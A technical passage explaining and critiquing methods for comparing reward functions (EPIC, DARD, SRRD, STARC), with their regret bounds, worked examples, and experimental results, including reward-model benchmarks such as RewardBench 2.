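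Gleave and colleagues say in their main text that the NPEC comparisons took 31 hours, while a reduced version of EPIC needed 17 seconds. Their appendix gives a shorter time for NPEC:

| Method | Time for 25 comparisons | Widest 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, reduced samples | 17 seconds | 0.023 |
| EPIC, full samples | 1.9 hours | 0.006 |
| ERC | 23 minutes | 0.016 |
| NPEC | 8.3 hours | 0.316 |
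| Training policies instead | 4.1 hours | – |

EPIC has a large advantage over NPEC on either figure. ERC is also fast, but its value of 0.56 is wrong despite the narrow interval, and more runs would have narrowed the interval further without correcting the value.

ERC is still worth computing when all the reward functions have similar shaping. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the EPIC distance between every running reward and every backflipping reward was about 0.71, as if they were unrelated. ERC distances were smaller when the two reward functions rewarded movement in the same direction, a real similarity that the EPIC distances did not reflect.

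### Rewards for impossible steps

EPIC's main practical fault is that it averages over steps, most of which could never happen, because S and S′ are independent. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A hand-written reward function usually gives such a step a sensible score, but a learned one could give it any score because its training data included nothing similar.

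In the two-state example, suppose the system can't stay in state 1, and from state 0 it stays or moves with equal probability. In the long run, it then makes the steps 0 → 0, 0 → 1 and 1 → 0 equally often. A learned reward function matches the original on all three but gives −9 to the impossible step 1 → 1. If the distribution used for the averages stays uniform, the average reward for leaving state 1 drops from 0.5 to −4.5. The canonical rewards for the three possible steps become 0.75, −0.75 and 5.75, compared with −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5 for the original. The EPIC distance is therefore 0.92, even though the plain Pearson distance on these steps is 0.

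The −9 is a real error if the system might later be able to stay in state 1. But a robot arm will not start jumping between positions after deployment, so a large distance caused by such impossible steps is misleading.

Broad distributions don't solve the problem. They dilute one wrong reward among thousands of correct ones, but a learned reward function may be wrong on most impossible steps, and in a large environment steps between nearly all pairs of states are impossible.

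### Using a model of the environment

Wulfe and colleagues' remedy is the *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance*, or DARD. It needs a transition model, which is a program that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Its formula closely resembles EPIC's:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S″)] − E[R(s, A, S′)] − γE[R(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that the model predicts after s, and S″ is one it predicts after s′, so the averages for s and s′ use steps that can happen. The rest of the method is the same, including the Pearson distance over a coverage distribution.

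The term R(S′, A, S″) is DARD's weak point because S″ is a successor of s′, not of S′. The formula can't use a successor of S′ here, because the potentials of S′ and S″ already appear in the other two averages and have to cancel. In a large environment, S′ and S″ are both close to the system's current state, so a step between them is at least nearly possible. The two-state example doesn't have this protection. When DARD canonicalises the step 0 → 0, S′ and S″ can both be state 1, which brings the −9 back into the calculation, so the distance falls only from 0.92 to 0.81.

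Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, the system steers to a goal while avoiding moving balls. In Reacher, it moves a robot arm to a target. They compared several reward functions with the true one and then trained a policy on each. These are the distances when the coverage distribution comes from random actions:

| Environment and reward function | DARD | EPIC | Plain Pearson | Trained policy's return |
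|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls: noise on impossible steps | 0.000 | 0.642 | 0.642 | 12.2 |
| Bouncing Balls: regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 0.642 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls: regression, random state pairs | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.642 | 11.9 |
| Bouncing Balls: preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 0.668 | 10.8 |
| Reacher: noise on impossible steps | 0.000 | 0.529 | 0.368 | 83.4 |
| Reacher: regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 0.371 | 82.3 |
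| Reacher: regression, random state pairs | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.370 | 80.4 |
| Reacher: preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 0.370 | 32.8 |

The regression models learned to predict a shaped version of the true reward directly, and the preference models learned from comparisons of runs. In Bouncing Balls, the regression model fitted well and trained a good policy. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.690, close to the value for unrelated rewards, while its DARD distance was 0.028. Canonicalising with EPIC was worse here than not canonicalising.

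Wulfe and colleagues confirmed the cause by training models on random state pairs, the same kind of impossible steps that EPIC uses. This change alone reduced the EPIC distance in Bouncing Balls from 0.690 to 0.014. However, they had chosen input features for that environment that they expected to cause trouble on impossible steps, so 0.690 is closer to a demonstration of the fault than to a typical case.

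Reacher is better evidence, since the models there received the plain states and action as input. Under EPIC, the preference model was slightly closer to the true reward than the regression model, although its policy achieved less than half the return. DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances of 0.064 for the preference model and 0.050 for the regression model were too close to show how much the policies would differ. In another Reacher test with 128 randomly generated reward functions, smaller DARD distances generally went with higher returns. Some of the exceptions were reward functions that mainly rewarded reaching the target, from which the policy learned slowly.

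DARD depends on its transition model, but errors in that model can't create a distance between two reward functions that are equivalent on every conceivable step. They can affect the distance when the reward functions really differ. If a driving simulator never predicts a collision, DARD may miss a disagreement about collisions unless the coverage distribution contains some. Transition errors also lowered the distance in Reacher when Wulfe and colleagues replaced the simulator with a learned transition model and took the coverage distribution from an expert policy. The learned model predicted movements that were too large, which put the arm clearly outside the target more often and made the rewards easier to predict. The distance for the regression model fell from 0.184 to 0.143, although the regression model was no better.

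DARD also does badly when neighbouring steps have nearly equal rewards. Suppose the rewards around a step lie between 5.00 and 5.02, and the learned reward function makes errors of about 0.05. Subtracting the local averages removes the shared value of about 5 and leaves mostly error. EPIC takes its averages over the whole environment, so it keeps the large differences between distant places.

DARD is useful only if at least some neighbouring steps have clearly different rewards. Wulfe and colleagues saw this in Point Maze, where a point moves in very short time steps and the reward changes smoothly. The distance between a regression model and the true reward was 0.195 under DARD and 0.015 under EPIC. With time steps five times as long, the distances were 0.016 and 0.006. The maze was easy for EPIC because the true reward did not depend on the next state and the learned models mostly didn't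 either.

### Recorded rewards with gaps

Both methods assume that the evaluator can get the reward for any step. Often the evaluator has only a record of steps and their rewards, such as patients' treatment histories. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) study what happens when most steps are missing from the record. They point out that a grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but a system that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Collecting more data from that system would not supply the rest.

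They show the effect on EPIC with eight states, one action and a reward of 1 for every step. They shaped this reward at random 1,000 times, with potentials of up to 20, and canonicalised the same step each time. With all the steps in the record, the canonicalised reward was always 0, which is correct. Its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the steps missing and 7.36 with 77% missing. The usual estimate divides by the full number of steps, including the missing ones, so it counts every missing reward as zero.

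Their own method, the *Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance* (SRRD), adds four more averages to the formula:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, A, S₁)] − E[R(s, A, S₂)] − γE[R(S₃, A, S₄)] + γ²E[R(S₁, A, S₅)] − γE[R(S₂, A, S₆)] + γE[R(S₃, A, S₆)] − γ²E[R(S₄, A, S₅)]

| Symbol | States it covers |
|---|---|
| S₁ | those that follow s′ |
| S₂ | those that follow s, except final states |
| S₃ | all states in which a recorded step starts |
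| S₄ | those that follow S₃ |
| S₅ | those that follow S₁ |
| S₆ | those that follow S₂ |

If the formula stopped after R(S₃, A, S₄), the potentials of S₁, S₂, S₃ and S₄ would be left over, because these four groups of states can all be different. The added averages cancel them. They also introduce the potentials of S₅ and S₆, which cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. Most of the averages use steps that follow one another in the record. The exceptions are the steps from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅, but at least some of their rewards should be available, since S₃ includes all of S₂ and S₄ includes all of S₁.

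Nyanhongo and colleagues support the method with a theorem that bounds how much shaping remains when steps are missing, relative to the size of the rewards. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the bound is M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. These bounds are weaker evidence than they look, because the proof allows the same worst-case leftover shaping, 2M, for all three methods. It then divides by Z times the number of terms that remain in each method's formula. SRRD has the most terms, so it gets the lowest bound.

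The experiments are more convincing. Nyanhongo and colleagues recorded steps separately for equivalent reward functions in a grid of 400 squares, then checked how close the measured distance came to zero. SRRD approached zero with fewer recorded steps than DARD or EPIC. When the system could only move to neighbouring squares, less than 10% of all combinations were recorded, and EPIC did hardly better than the plain Pearson distance.

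They also used the distances to work out which of several agents had produced a given reward function, by finding the most similar reward functions whose agents were known. With StarCraft II game scores as rewards, SRRD identified the correct agent in 76.5% of cases, DARD in 69.5%, EPIC in 67.4% and the plain distance in 65.5%. Over 28 combinations of task and reward type, SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 and better than DARD in 24. Its advantage was usually smaller for rewards learned from behaviour than for hand-written ones. The researchers had deliberately added shaping to some of the hand-written rewards.

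A simpler change, dividing each sum by the number of rewards on record instead of the number expected, recovers part of the benefit. It generally made all three methods more accurate when data were scarce, though SRRD was still the most accurate below about 20% coverage. SRRD requires a lot of computation, however. With 100 transitions and 100 state–action pairs, SRRD and DARD need about a million evaluations, while EPIC needs on the order of 10,000. STARC, the family of distances that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2023, includes versions that remove shaping by computing the expected return from every state, which can take even more computation.

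None of these methods helps with errors that are not shaping. When Nyanhongo and colleagues added random noise of up to five times the largest shaped reward, SRRD, DARD and EPIC all performed about as badly as the plain Pearson distance. It therefore makes sense to compute the plain distance as well. If canonicalisation reduces it a lot, shaping explains much of the apparent disagreement. If canonicalisation increases it, the likely explanations are that similar shaping was hiding a real disagreement or that one reward function gives unreliable scores to steps it never saw in training. Scoring a sample of those steps and checking the values is a quick way to find out which.

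## Judging what a small distance guarantees

Whether a distance of 0.05 is good enough depends on how much return a policy could lose by following the reward model instead of the reference. This loss, called the *regret*, is the difference in expected return, as scored by the reference, between a policy that is optimal for the reference and one that is optimal for the reward model. If the first has an expected return of 30 and the second 27, the regret is 3.

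### EPIC's regret bound

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits the regret. If R is the reference, then:

regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂(1 − γ)⁻¹ × EPIC distance

The factor ‖R‖₂ measures the typical size of the reference's rewards as the square root of the average squared reward over the coverage distribution. The bound includes it because multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the regret by 10 but leaves the distance unchanged. The factor (1 − γ)⁻¹ is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, which converts an error per step into an error in the return. It equals 20 when γ = 0.95.

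Whether the bound is useful usually depends on K, the largest ratio of how often an optimised policy makes a transition, at any one point in a run, to how often that transition appears in the coverage distribution. The distance reflects an average over the sampled transitions, so it can be small even when the error on a rare transition is large. If a transition makes up one in 1,000 of the samples but an optimised policy makes it half the time, K is at least 500.

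The factor of 16 is 2 × 2 × 4. The EPIC distance is half the root-mean-square gap between the two canonical rewards after rescaling, so the first 2 recovers the full gap. The second 2 accounts for the reward model being wrong about both policies, since it can undervalue the better one and overvalue the worse one. The 4 comes from converting the canonical rewards back to the original ones. Canonicalisation adds and subtracts four terms, each no larger than ‖R‖₂, so it can make the rewards up to four times as large.

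Suppose every reward is 1 or −1, so ‖R‖₂ = 1, and let γ = 0.95 and the distance be 0.01. For K = 1, the bound is 16 × 20 × 0.01 = 3.2. Returns lie between −20 and 20, so the policy loses at most 8% of the possible range. For K = 100, the bound is 320, which is useless because no policy could lose more than 40. Reducing the bound to 3.2 would require a distance of 0.0001, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.99999998.

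### How large K can be

K rarely reaches its ideal value of 1. In a deterministic environment, a policy that makes 50 different transitions on the way to a goal makes each one with probability 1 at some time step. At least one of the 50 must make up 2% or less of the samples, so K is at least 50. K is this large partly because it treats each time step separately. The proof still works if K instead compares a transition's discounted share of the whole run with its share of the samples, and this ratio is never larger.

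With uniform coverage, K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. This limit is 100,000 for 100 states and 10 actions, and far larger for free-form text. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions and leaving out impossible ones, which lowers K. But if the samples leave out a single transition that an optimised policy makes, K is infinite and there is no bound. The evaluator also can't calculate K exactly without the two optimal policies, which EPIC is meant to avoid training.

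The other factors are easier to improve. By the same proof, an evaluator can replace 16‖R‖₂ with four times the standard deviation of the reference's canonical rewards on the sampled transitions, which is often much smaller. This also avoids a problem noted by Skalse and colleagues, that some of the EPIC theory holds only if the coverage distribution is the one the canonicalisation averages over. In practice the two usually differ, because the samples come from real runs and the averages don't.

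In continuous environments, a policy may follow a path that no sample hits exactly, so K gives no useful bound. Gleave and colleagues therefore assume that rewards change only gradually between neighbouring transitions, and they add a term to the bound for how far the policy's transitions lie from the sampled ones. This term does not shrink with the EPIC distance, but they prove separately that the regret still goes to zero as the distance does, as long as the coverage distribution reaches every region.

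### Reward size and reward at stake

Skalse and colleagues object that the bound depends on the size of the rewards, when what matters is the difference in return between the best and worst policies. The two can be very different. Suppose a system is always in state X or Y and can take action a or b, but a coin toss decides the next state whatever it does.

| Action and next state | Reference | Reward model |
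|---|---|---|
| a, X | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| a, Y | −9.9 | −10.1 |
| b, X | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| b, Y | −10.1 | −9.9 |

Action a is worth 0.1 on average under the reference and −0.1 under the reward model, and the values are reversed for b. The best policy under one is therefore the worst under the other. But the coin toss causes nearly all the variation in both columns, so their correlation is 0.9998 and the EPIC distance, with uniform distributions, is only 0.01. With γ = 0.95, a policy trained on the reward model loses 4, the largest loss possible. The regret bound of 64 is correct, but it doesn't show that the reward model is as bad as possible.

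Shrinking the difference between the two actions can bring the distance as close to zero as one likes. Skalse and colleagues prove that such pairs of reward functions exist for every environment. In a deterministic environment, giving both reward functions the same large rewards for impossible steps has the same effect as the coin toss.

EPIC can also greatly overstate how much two reward functions differ. Suppose one function gives a reward of 1 when a particular action in a particular state leaves the system in that state, and 0.1 when it moves the system to another. A second function swaps these two values, and both give zero for every other step. Whatever the transition probabilities are, both functions rank policies by how often they take this action in this state, with earlier uses counting for more, so they put all policies in the same order. Yet with two states, two actions, γ = 0.5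 and uniform distributions, the EPIC distance between them is 0.74, slightly larger than for unrelated rewards.

The case for DARD is weaker, because Wulfe and colleagues proved no regret bound for it. Skalse and colleagues also point out that DARD's canonicalisation, unlike EPIC's, is not a kind of shaping, because its last term depends jointly on the current and next states in a way that a shaping term cannot. They could not establish whether a reward and its DARD canonical form always rank policies the same way.

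Their counterexample is a system that moves through three states in a fixed cycle, whatever the action. Two reward functions give 0 to every possible step and opposite scores to the impossible ones. All policies therefore perform equally well under both functions, but with γ = 0.9 and uniform distributions the DARD distance between them is 0.998, almost the same as for opposite rewards. The example depends on a coverage distribution that includes impossible steps. Wulfe and colleagues took their coverage distribution from actual runs, so the example doesn't undermine their experiments.

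### How STARC works

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances that use the environment's transition probabilities from the start. The first step is again canonicalisation, but it removes S′-redistribution as well as shaping, in line with the theorem of Skalse and Abate on the order of policies. The most practical version is *value-adjusted levelling*, or VAL:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

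Here S′ is a state that can actually follow s when the system takes action a. V^π(s) is the expected return from s under any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random. Shaping lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s), so the potentials cancel, and averaging over S′ removes redistribution. The result measures how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start.

The earlier two-route example shows the cancellation. If π picks a route at random, its expected returns under the original reward are 7 from the start, 10 from X and 0 from Y. Under the shaped reward, they are 5, 30 and −30.

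| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start → X | 0 | −20 | 2 |
| Start → Y | 5 | 30 | −2 |
| X → rest | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Y → rest | 0 | −30 | 0 |

For the shaped step to X, for example, the formula gives −20 − 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 2.

The second step normalises each canonical reward by dividing it by its size. The size can be any norm, such as the sum of the absolute values, the square root of the sum of squares, or the reward at stake. A reward function that gives every policy the same return has a canonical form of 0 everywhere, which this step leaves unchanged.

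Finally, the evaluator measures the distance between the two normalised rewards, again with any norm. If both steps use the square root of the sum of squares and the evaluator halves the result, the scale is the same as EPIC's. The STARC distance in the coin-toss example is then 1, because the canonical rewards are exactly opposite. For the two reward functions whose EPIC distance was 0.74, the STARC distance is 0.

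VAL only requires sampling from the environment, not a formula for the transition probabilities. But in a large environment, it requires training a neural network to estimate V^π for each reward function. Nyanhongo and colleagues restrict their work to distances that avoid this kind of policy evaluation. Another version of STARC uses the smallest equivalent reward as the canonical form. It gives tighter bounds, but Skalse and colleagues found that it took too much computation to include even in a test with 32 states.

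### Soundness and completeness

Suppose a policy changes from π₁ to π₂, and the reward model scores π₂ at least as high as π₁. A distance is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, by the reference's count, no change of this kind ever loses more than:

U × reward at stake × distance

A distance measure is *complete* if there is also a positive constant L such that, for any two reward functions, at least one policy change that the reward model approves of loses L × reward at stake × distance or more. A small distance is sufficient for low regret if the measure is sound, and necessary if it is complete. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance has both properties. Their guarantee covers any change that the reward model approves of, including a change from one mediocre policy to another, while the bound of Gleave and colleagues covers only optimal policies. The broader coverage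 is an advantage when training stops short of the optimum.

Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. Let W be the worst loss for some pair of reward functions, as a fraction of the reward at stake. Completeness of the first distance gives L₁d₁ ≤ W, and soundness of the second gives W ≤ U₂d₂. So d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)d₂, and swapping the two distances gives d₂ ≤ (U₁/L₂)d₁.

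For practical purposes, Skalse and colleagues go too far in concluding that they have essentially settled how to measure the distance between reward functions. Their theorem shows only that the constants exist, and the values depend on the environment. A distance of 0.01 limits the loss to 5% of the reward at stake if U is 5, but allows the loss of all of it if U is 100. EPIC's bound has an explicit constant, though it is often too large for the bound to be useful.

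### The angle between two reward functions

These constants have a geometric explanation. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates measure how often it makes each possible transition, with later transitions counting for less. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in that direction. If two reward functions point in nearly the same direction, a policy change that increases return under one usually increases it under the other. The wider the angle between them, the more a policy change can increase return under one while reducing it under the other.

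Every STARC distance measures this angle up to constant factors and excludes any part of the reward that no policy can affect. In the halved version, an angle θ between the two canonical rewards gives a distance of sin(θ/2). A distance of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of about 1.1°, 0.71 to a right angle, and 1 to opposite directions.

How much loss a small angle allows depends on the shape that the policies' points fill. If the shape is a disc, an angle of 1.1° allows a loss of 2% of the reward at stake. If it is an ellipse 100 times as long as it is wide, and the reference direction lies along the short axis, the same angle allows a loss of 89%, because policies can barely vary in what the reference rewards but can vary a lot in the direction where the reward model is slightly wrong. An evaluator who has a few very different policies can check for this by comparing how much their returns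 vary under the reference with how much the two reward functions differ on them.

### Two tests of STARC

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 measures to see how well each predicts regret. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and random pairs of reward functions for each. Because two random reward functions are nearly always unrelated, the researchers also compared the first of each pair with 16 points on the straight line towards the second. This gave 49,152 comparisons. For each, they calculated the regret between the two optimal policies as a share of the reward at stake, averaged over both directions.

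The table shows the correlation with regret when both the normalisation and the distance use the square root of the sum of squares. In the last column, each transition counts in proportion to its probability, so impossible transitions don't count.

| Canonicalisation | Unweighted | Weighted by transition probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 |
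| VAL without averaging over S′ | 0.782 | 0.845 |
| STARC with VAL | 0.856 | 0.856 |

STARC is clearly ahead in the first column, and VAL beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of 42 combinations of norms. In the second column, though, STARC's lead over EPIC shrinks from 0.078 to 0.033. More than half of the advantage therefore came from ignoring impossible transitions, which an evaluator can also do with EPIC. These transitions put EPIC at a disadvantage in this test because their rewards were random too and, on average, only about five of the 32 states could follow a given action.

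The choice of norms also affected how well VAL performed, even though all the versions tested are equivalent in theory up to constant factors. The correlation ranged from 0.707 to 0.873 and was highest with sums of absolute values. Without normalisation, no version of VAL got above 0.171, so leaving out normalisation lowered the correlation far more than leaving out canonicalisation did.

The second test used Reacher, the simulated robot arm, where the evaluator has to estimate everything from samples. Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with four others. Their distances run from 0 to 2 because they did not halve them, and unrelated rewards are 1.41 apart.

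| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance | Correct distance |
|---|---|---|
| The same reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| A reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 | small |
| A random reward | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimates are in the right order, but their values are badly off. An evaluator who accepted only distances below 0.5 would have rejected a reward function that is equivalent to the true one. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise inflates the estimates because the calculation adds up absolute values, but that can't be the whole explanation because the last estimate is too low. A more likely cause is that separate errors in estimating V^π make equivalent rewards look less alike and opposite rewards look less opposite, which pulls every estimate towards 1.41.

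The guarantees apply to the exact distance, so they don't hold for estimates this poor. A simple precaution is to run the procedure twice on the same reward function, training a new network for V^π each time. The exact distance is 0, so anything above that is estimation error.

### When the environment changes

EPIC's main advantage is that it does not assume a particular environment. Gleave and colleagues designed it for reward functions learned in one environment and used in another, so its canonicalisation does not use the transition probabilities. The regret bound holds in any environment with the same states, actions and discount, as long as K is large enough for the optimal policies there. Skalse and colleagues strengthen this result by proving that a bound of the same form, scaled by ‖R‖₂, covers any change of policy that raises expected return under the reward model, with one constant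 for all transition probabilities and starting states.

STARC's guarantees apply only to the environment whose transition probabilities were used to compute the distance. In the earlier example of S′-redistribution, STARC would put the rewards of 70 and −270 at a distance of 0 from a constant reward of 2, although the two reward functions stop being equivalent as soon as the probabilities change. EPIC would treat them as different even under the original probabilities.

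Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a serious limitation, because an evaluator can calculate the distance with the new environment's transition probabilities. This resolves the problem if someone can already sample from that environment, but not if the system's users or surroundings will change in ways that nobody can simulate yet.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study methods that infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. They prove that if such a method assumes even slightly wrong transition probabilities or a slightly wrong discount, the inferred reward can be at a STARC distance of about 0.5 from the true one. They describe rewards this far apart as nearly unrelated. By their own formula, unrelated rewards are 0.71 apart and a distance of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, which is closer than their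 description suggests but still a large error.

For example, shaping for a discount of γ = 0.95 does not cancel completely if the true discount is 0.96. A term of 0.01Φ(s′) remains at every step, which is 10 points when the potential Φ(s′) is 1,000. EPIC has the same weakness because its formula also contains γ. These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate note that they might disappear if one could rule out such extreme reward functions in advance.

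Gleave and colleagues point out that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret because no distance that covers every environment can. If the next state is random whatever the system does, all policies have the same expected return, so even the worst reward model leads to zero regret. A lower bound, or completeness, is possible only for a distance that takes the environment into account.

They also tested whether EPIC distances predict results after the environment changes. They learned reward functions in Point Maze, measured their distances from the true reward there, and then trained policies in that maze and in a version with the wall moved. A policy trained in the first maze would run straight into the moved wall.

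| Reward function | EPIC distance, original maze | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned by regression | 0.036 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

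The distances from the original maze correctly separated the two good reward models from the two bad ones in the new maze, but did not correctly rank the two good ones. With the wall moved, the preference model produced the best policy, better even than training on the true reward, although its distance was about twice that of the regression model. Differences this small reflect how easily a policy learns from each reward more than which reward is closer to the truth.

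## Choosing the outputs on which to compare

Two graders' scores can be almost perfectly correlated on one set of outputs and uncorrelated on another. Suppose they score eight responses. Four are poor, with score pairs of (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), and four are good, with (8, 8), (8, 9), (9, 8) and (9, 9). Over all eight responses, the correlation is 0.98 and the Pearson distance is 0.1. Over the four good ones, the correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.71. Someone can rely on the 0.1 figure when using one of these graders to throw out poor responses, but not when using it to pick the best of several good ones.

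### Random, expert and mixed coverage

Gleave and colleagues tested how much the choice of sample affects EPIC distances in Point Maze, where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They measured the distances over steps from three sources: a policy that moves at random, an expert policy trained on the true reward, and a mixture that switches between the two about every 20 steps.

They compared the true reward with the four learned reward functions from the previous section and with Mirage, a reward function they designed to make the comparison misleading. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the start, on the other side of the wall, where the reward is higher than at the goal.

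| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return of a policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
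| Mirage | 0.017 | under 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Changing the source of the steps changed the distance for each of the four learned reward functions by less than a factor of two and left their order the same. The two simpler methods were much less stable. Over random steps, episode return correlation put the states-only model 22 times as far from the truth as the preference model, and NPEC put it 96 times as far. Over expert steps, the ratios were about 1.5 and 2, respectively.

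Mirage appears closer to the true reward than the regression model does over random steps, and it appears perfect over expert steps, yet policies trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. Only the mixture of expert and random steps reveals the problem, because the expert stretches carry the point around the wall and the random stretches make it stray from the direct path, so it sometimes comes near the spot.

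On the random steps, the 95% confidence interval for Mirage's distance ran from 0.003 to 0.035, while the intervals for the learned reward functions stayed within 1% of the mean. A distance that varies this much between samples probably depends on a few rare outputs with large disagreements, and an evaluator should look for them. On the expert steps, an evaluator would have had no such warning, because even the upper end of Mirage's interval was below 0.0001.

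Even a mixture would have missed the spot if the spot had been in a corner that neither policy approaches. Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that doesn't involve inspecting the reward function's internals, including training a policy on it, is informative only about the steps it visits. In their regret bound, K is enormous for a policy that heads for a spot the samples hardly contain.

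Sampling too narrowly can also make a good reward function look bad. In another test, Gleave and colleagues confined the random policy to a tiny square away from the goal. The regression model's distance from the true reward was then 0.705, even though it trains a nearly perfect policy, while Mirage's distance was less than 0.001. This is probably because the true reward hardly changes within the square, so the regression model's small errors dominate the correlation, as small errors do for the four good responses above.

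### Training a fresh policy on a finished reward

The two reward functions learned from demonstrations had a flaw that did not show up during their own training. The method trains a policy alongside each reward function, and these policies had returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as those of policies trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the finished reward functions did far worse, as the table shows. The rewards were apparently reasonable for the steps the original policies took, but not for the steps an untrained policy takes.

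*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) studies this kind of failure in reward models learned from preferences. A policy called the *sampler* trains on the current reward model and produces runs of the task. A simulated judge compares pieces of these runs, the reward model learns from the comparisons, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the researchers freeze the reward model and train a new policy, the *relearner*, on it from scratch.

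An experiment in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, varied how long the sampler trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, with the number of comparisons fixed. It used ten learned reward models per setting and five relearners per reward model. Longer sampler training made the samplers better but the relearners worse. An evaluator who judged the reward models by their samplers would therefore have preferred the ones that were worse at training a new policy.

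The mix of runs that the judge compared may explain this. With the long training budget, nearly all the runs came from an already good sampler, so the reward model had few examples of poor or middling behaviour to learn from. With the short budget, the examples covered the whole range. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits to good behaviour and then gives poor guidance to a policy that starts out bad.

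A second experiment used a small grid with two rooms, with a reward for staying in the inner one. The samplers rarely went outside it, so the reward model's scores there were mostly guesswork, and some were higher than any score inside. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, although the averaging had hardly affected the samplers.

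These are small environments, and the effect of the training budget did not appear in the grid experiments. Language models also don't start from random behaviour, so a new policy is less likely to produce outputs completely unlike those the reward model was trained on. But developers reuse reward models on new versions of a language model, which makes the new version a kind of relearner. A comparison meant to inform such reuse should include outputs from the start of the new version's training, even if they are clumsy.

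### Benchmark pairs

For language models, the easiest choice is an existing labelled set of prompts and responses. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), which proposes a way for reward models to improve during training, tests them on six such benchmarks. RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and the human-preference part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark measure how often the reward model ranks the right response first. RM-Bench tests whether a response's style affects how the model scores its content, and the other two focus on correctness and on complex real-world responses.

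A benchmark is good for comparing many reward models on equal terms, but the results depend on where the responses came from. For the factuality part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues collected some wrong answers that language models gave naturally and others that models gave when told to include subtle errors. Reward models had more trouble with the natural errors, so a test made only of planted errors would overstate how well a grader catches natural ones.

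RewardBench 2 also provides the best evidence that choosing a reward model by its results on benchmark pairs can lead to the wrong choice for training. The policy was an early version of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. RewardBench 2 calls a reward model "on-policy" if it comes from the same line of models as the policy. The term does not mean that the reward model was tested on outputs sampled from the policy. The table gives the average task scores when each of the 17 reward models from the PPO test was used to pick the best of 16 responses and when it was used to train the policy. Without training, the policy scored 54.1.

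| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 built on Tulu, deliberately bad | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 built on Tulu, trained on different prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The top-scoring reward models that trained poor policies were the three built on Llama. Their policies barely improved on the starting score. A small difference in origin was enough to cause this, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model. Switching to another benchmark would not have helped. On all five benchmarks that Malik and colleagues checked, the best Llama-based reward model beat the reward model that produced the best policy, yet its own policy scored 54.5, compared with 60.7 for the best policy.

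The responses in the best-of-16 column came from the same model that PPO started from, and the Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among them. So comparing the reward models on samples from the current policy would probably also have favoured the wrong ones. The Llama-based models must either misjudge outputs that appear only later in training or give scores that steer the training poorly, for example because the scores are too close together, the problem Razin and colleagues described. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. One caveat is that the best-of-16 prompts were test questions, not the prompts used in PPO.

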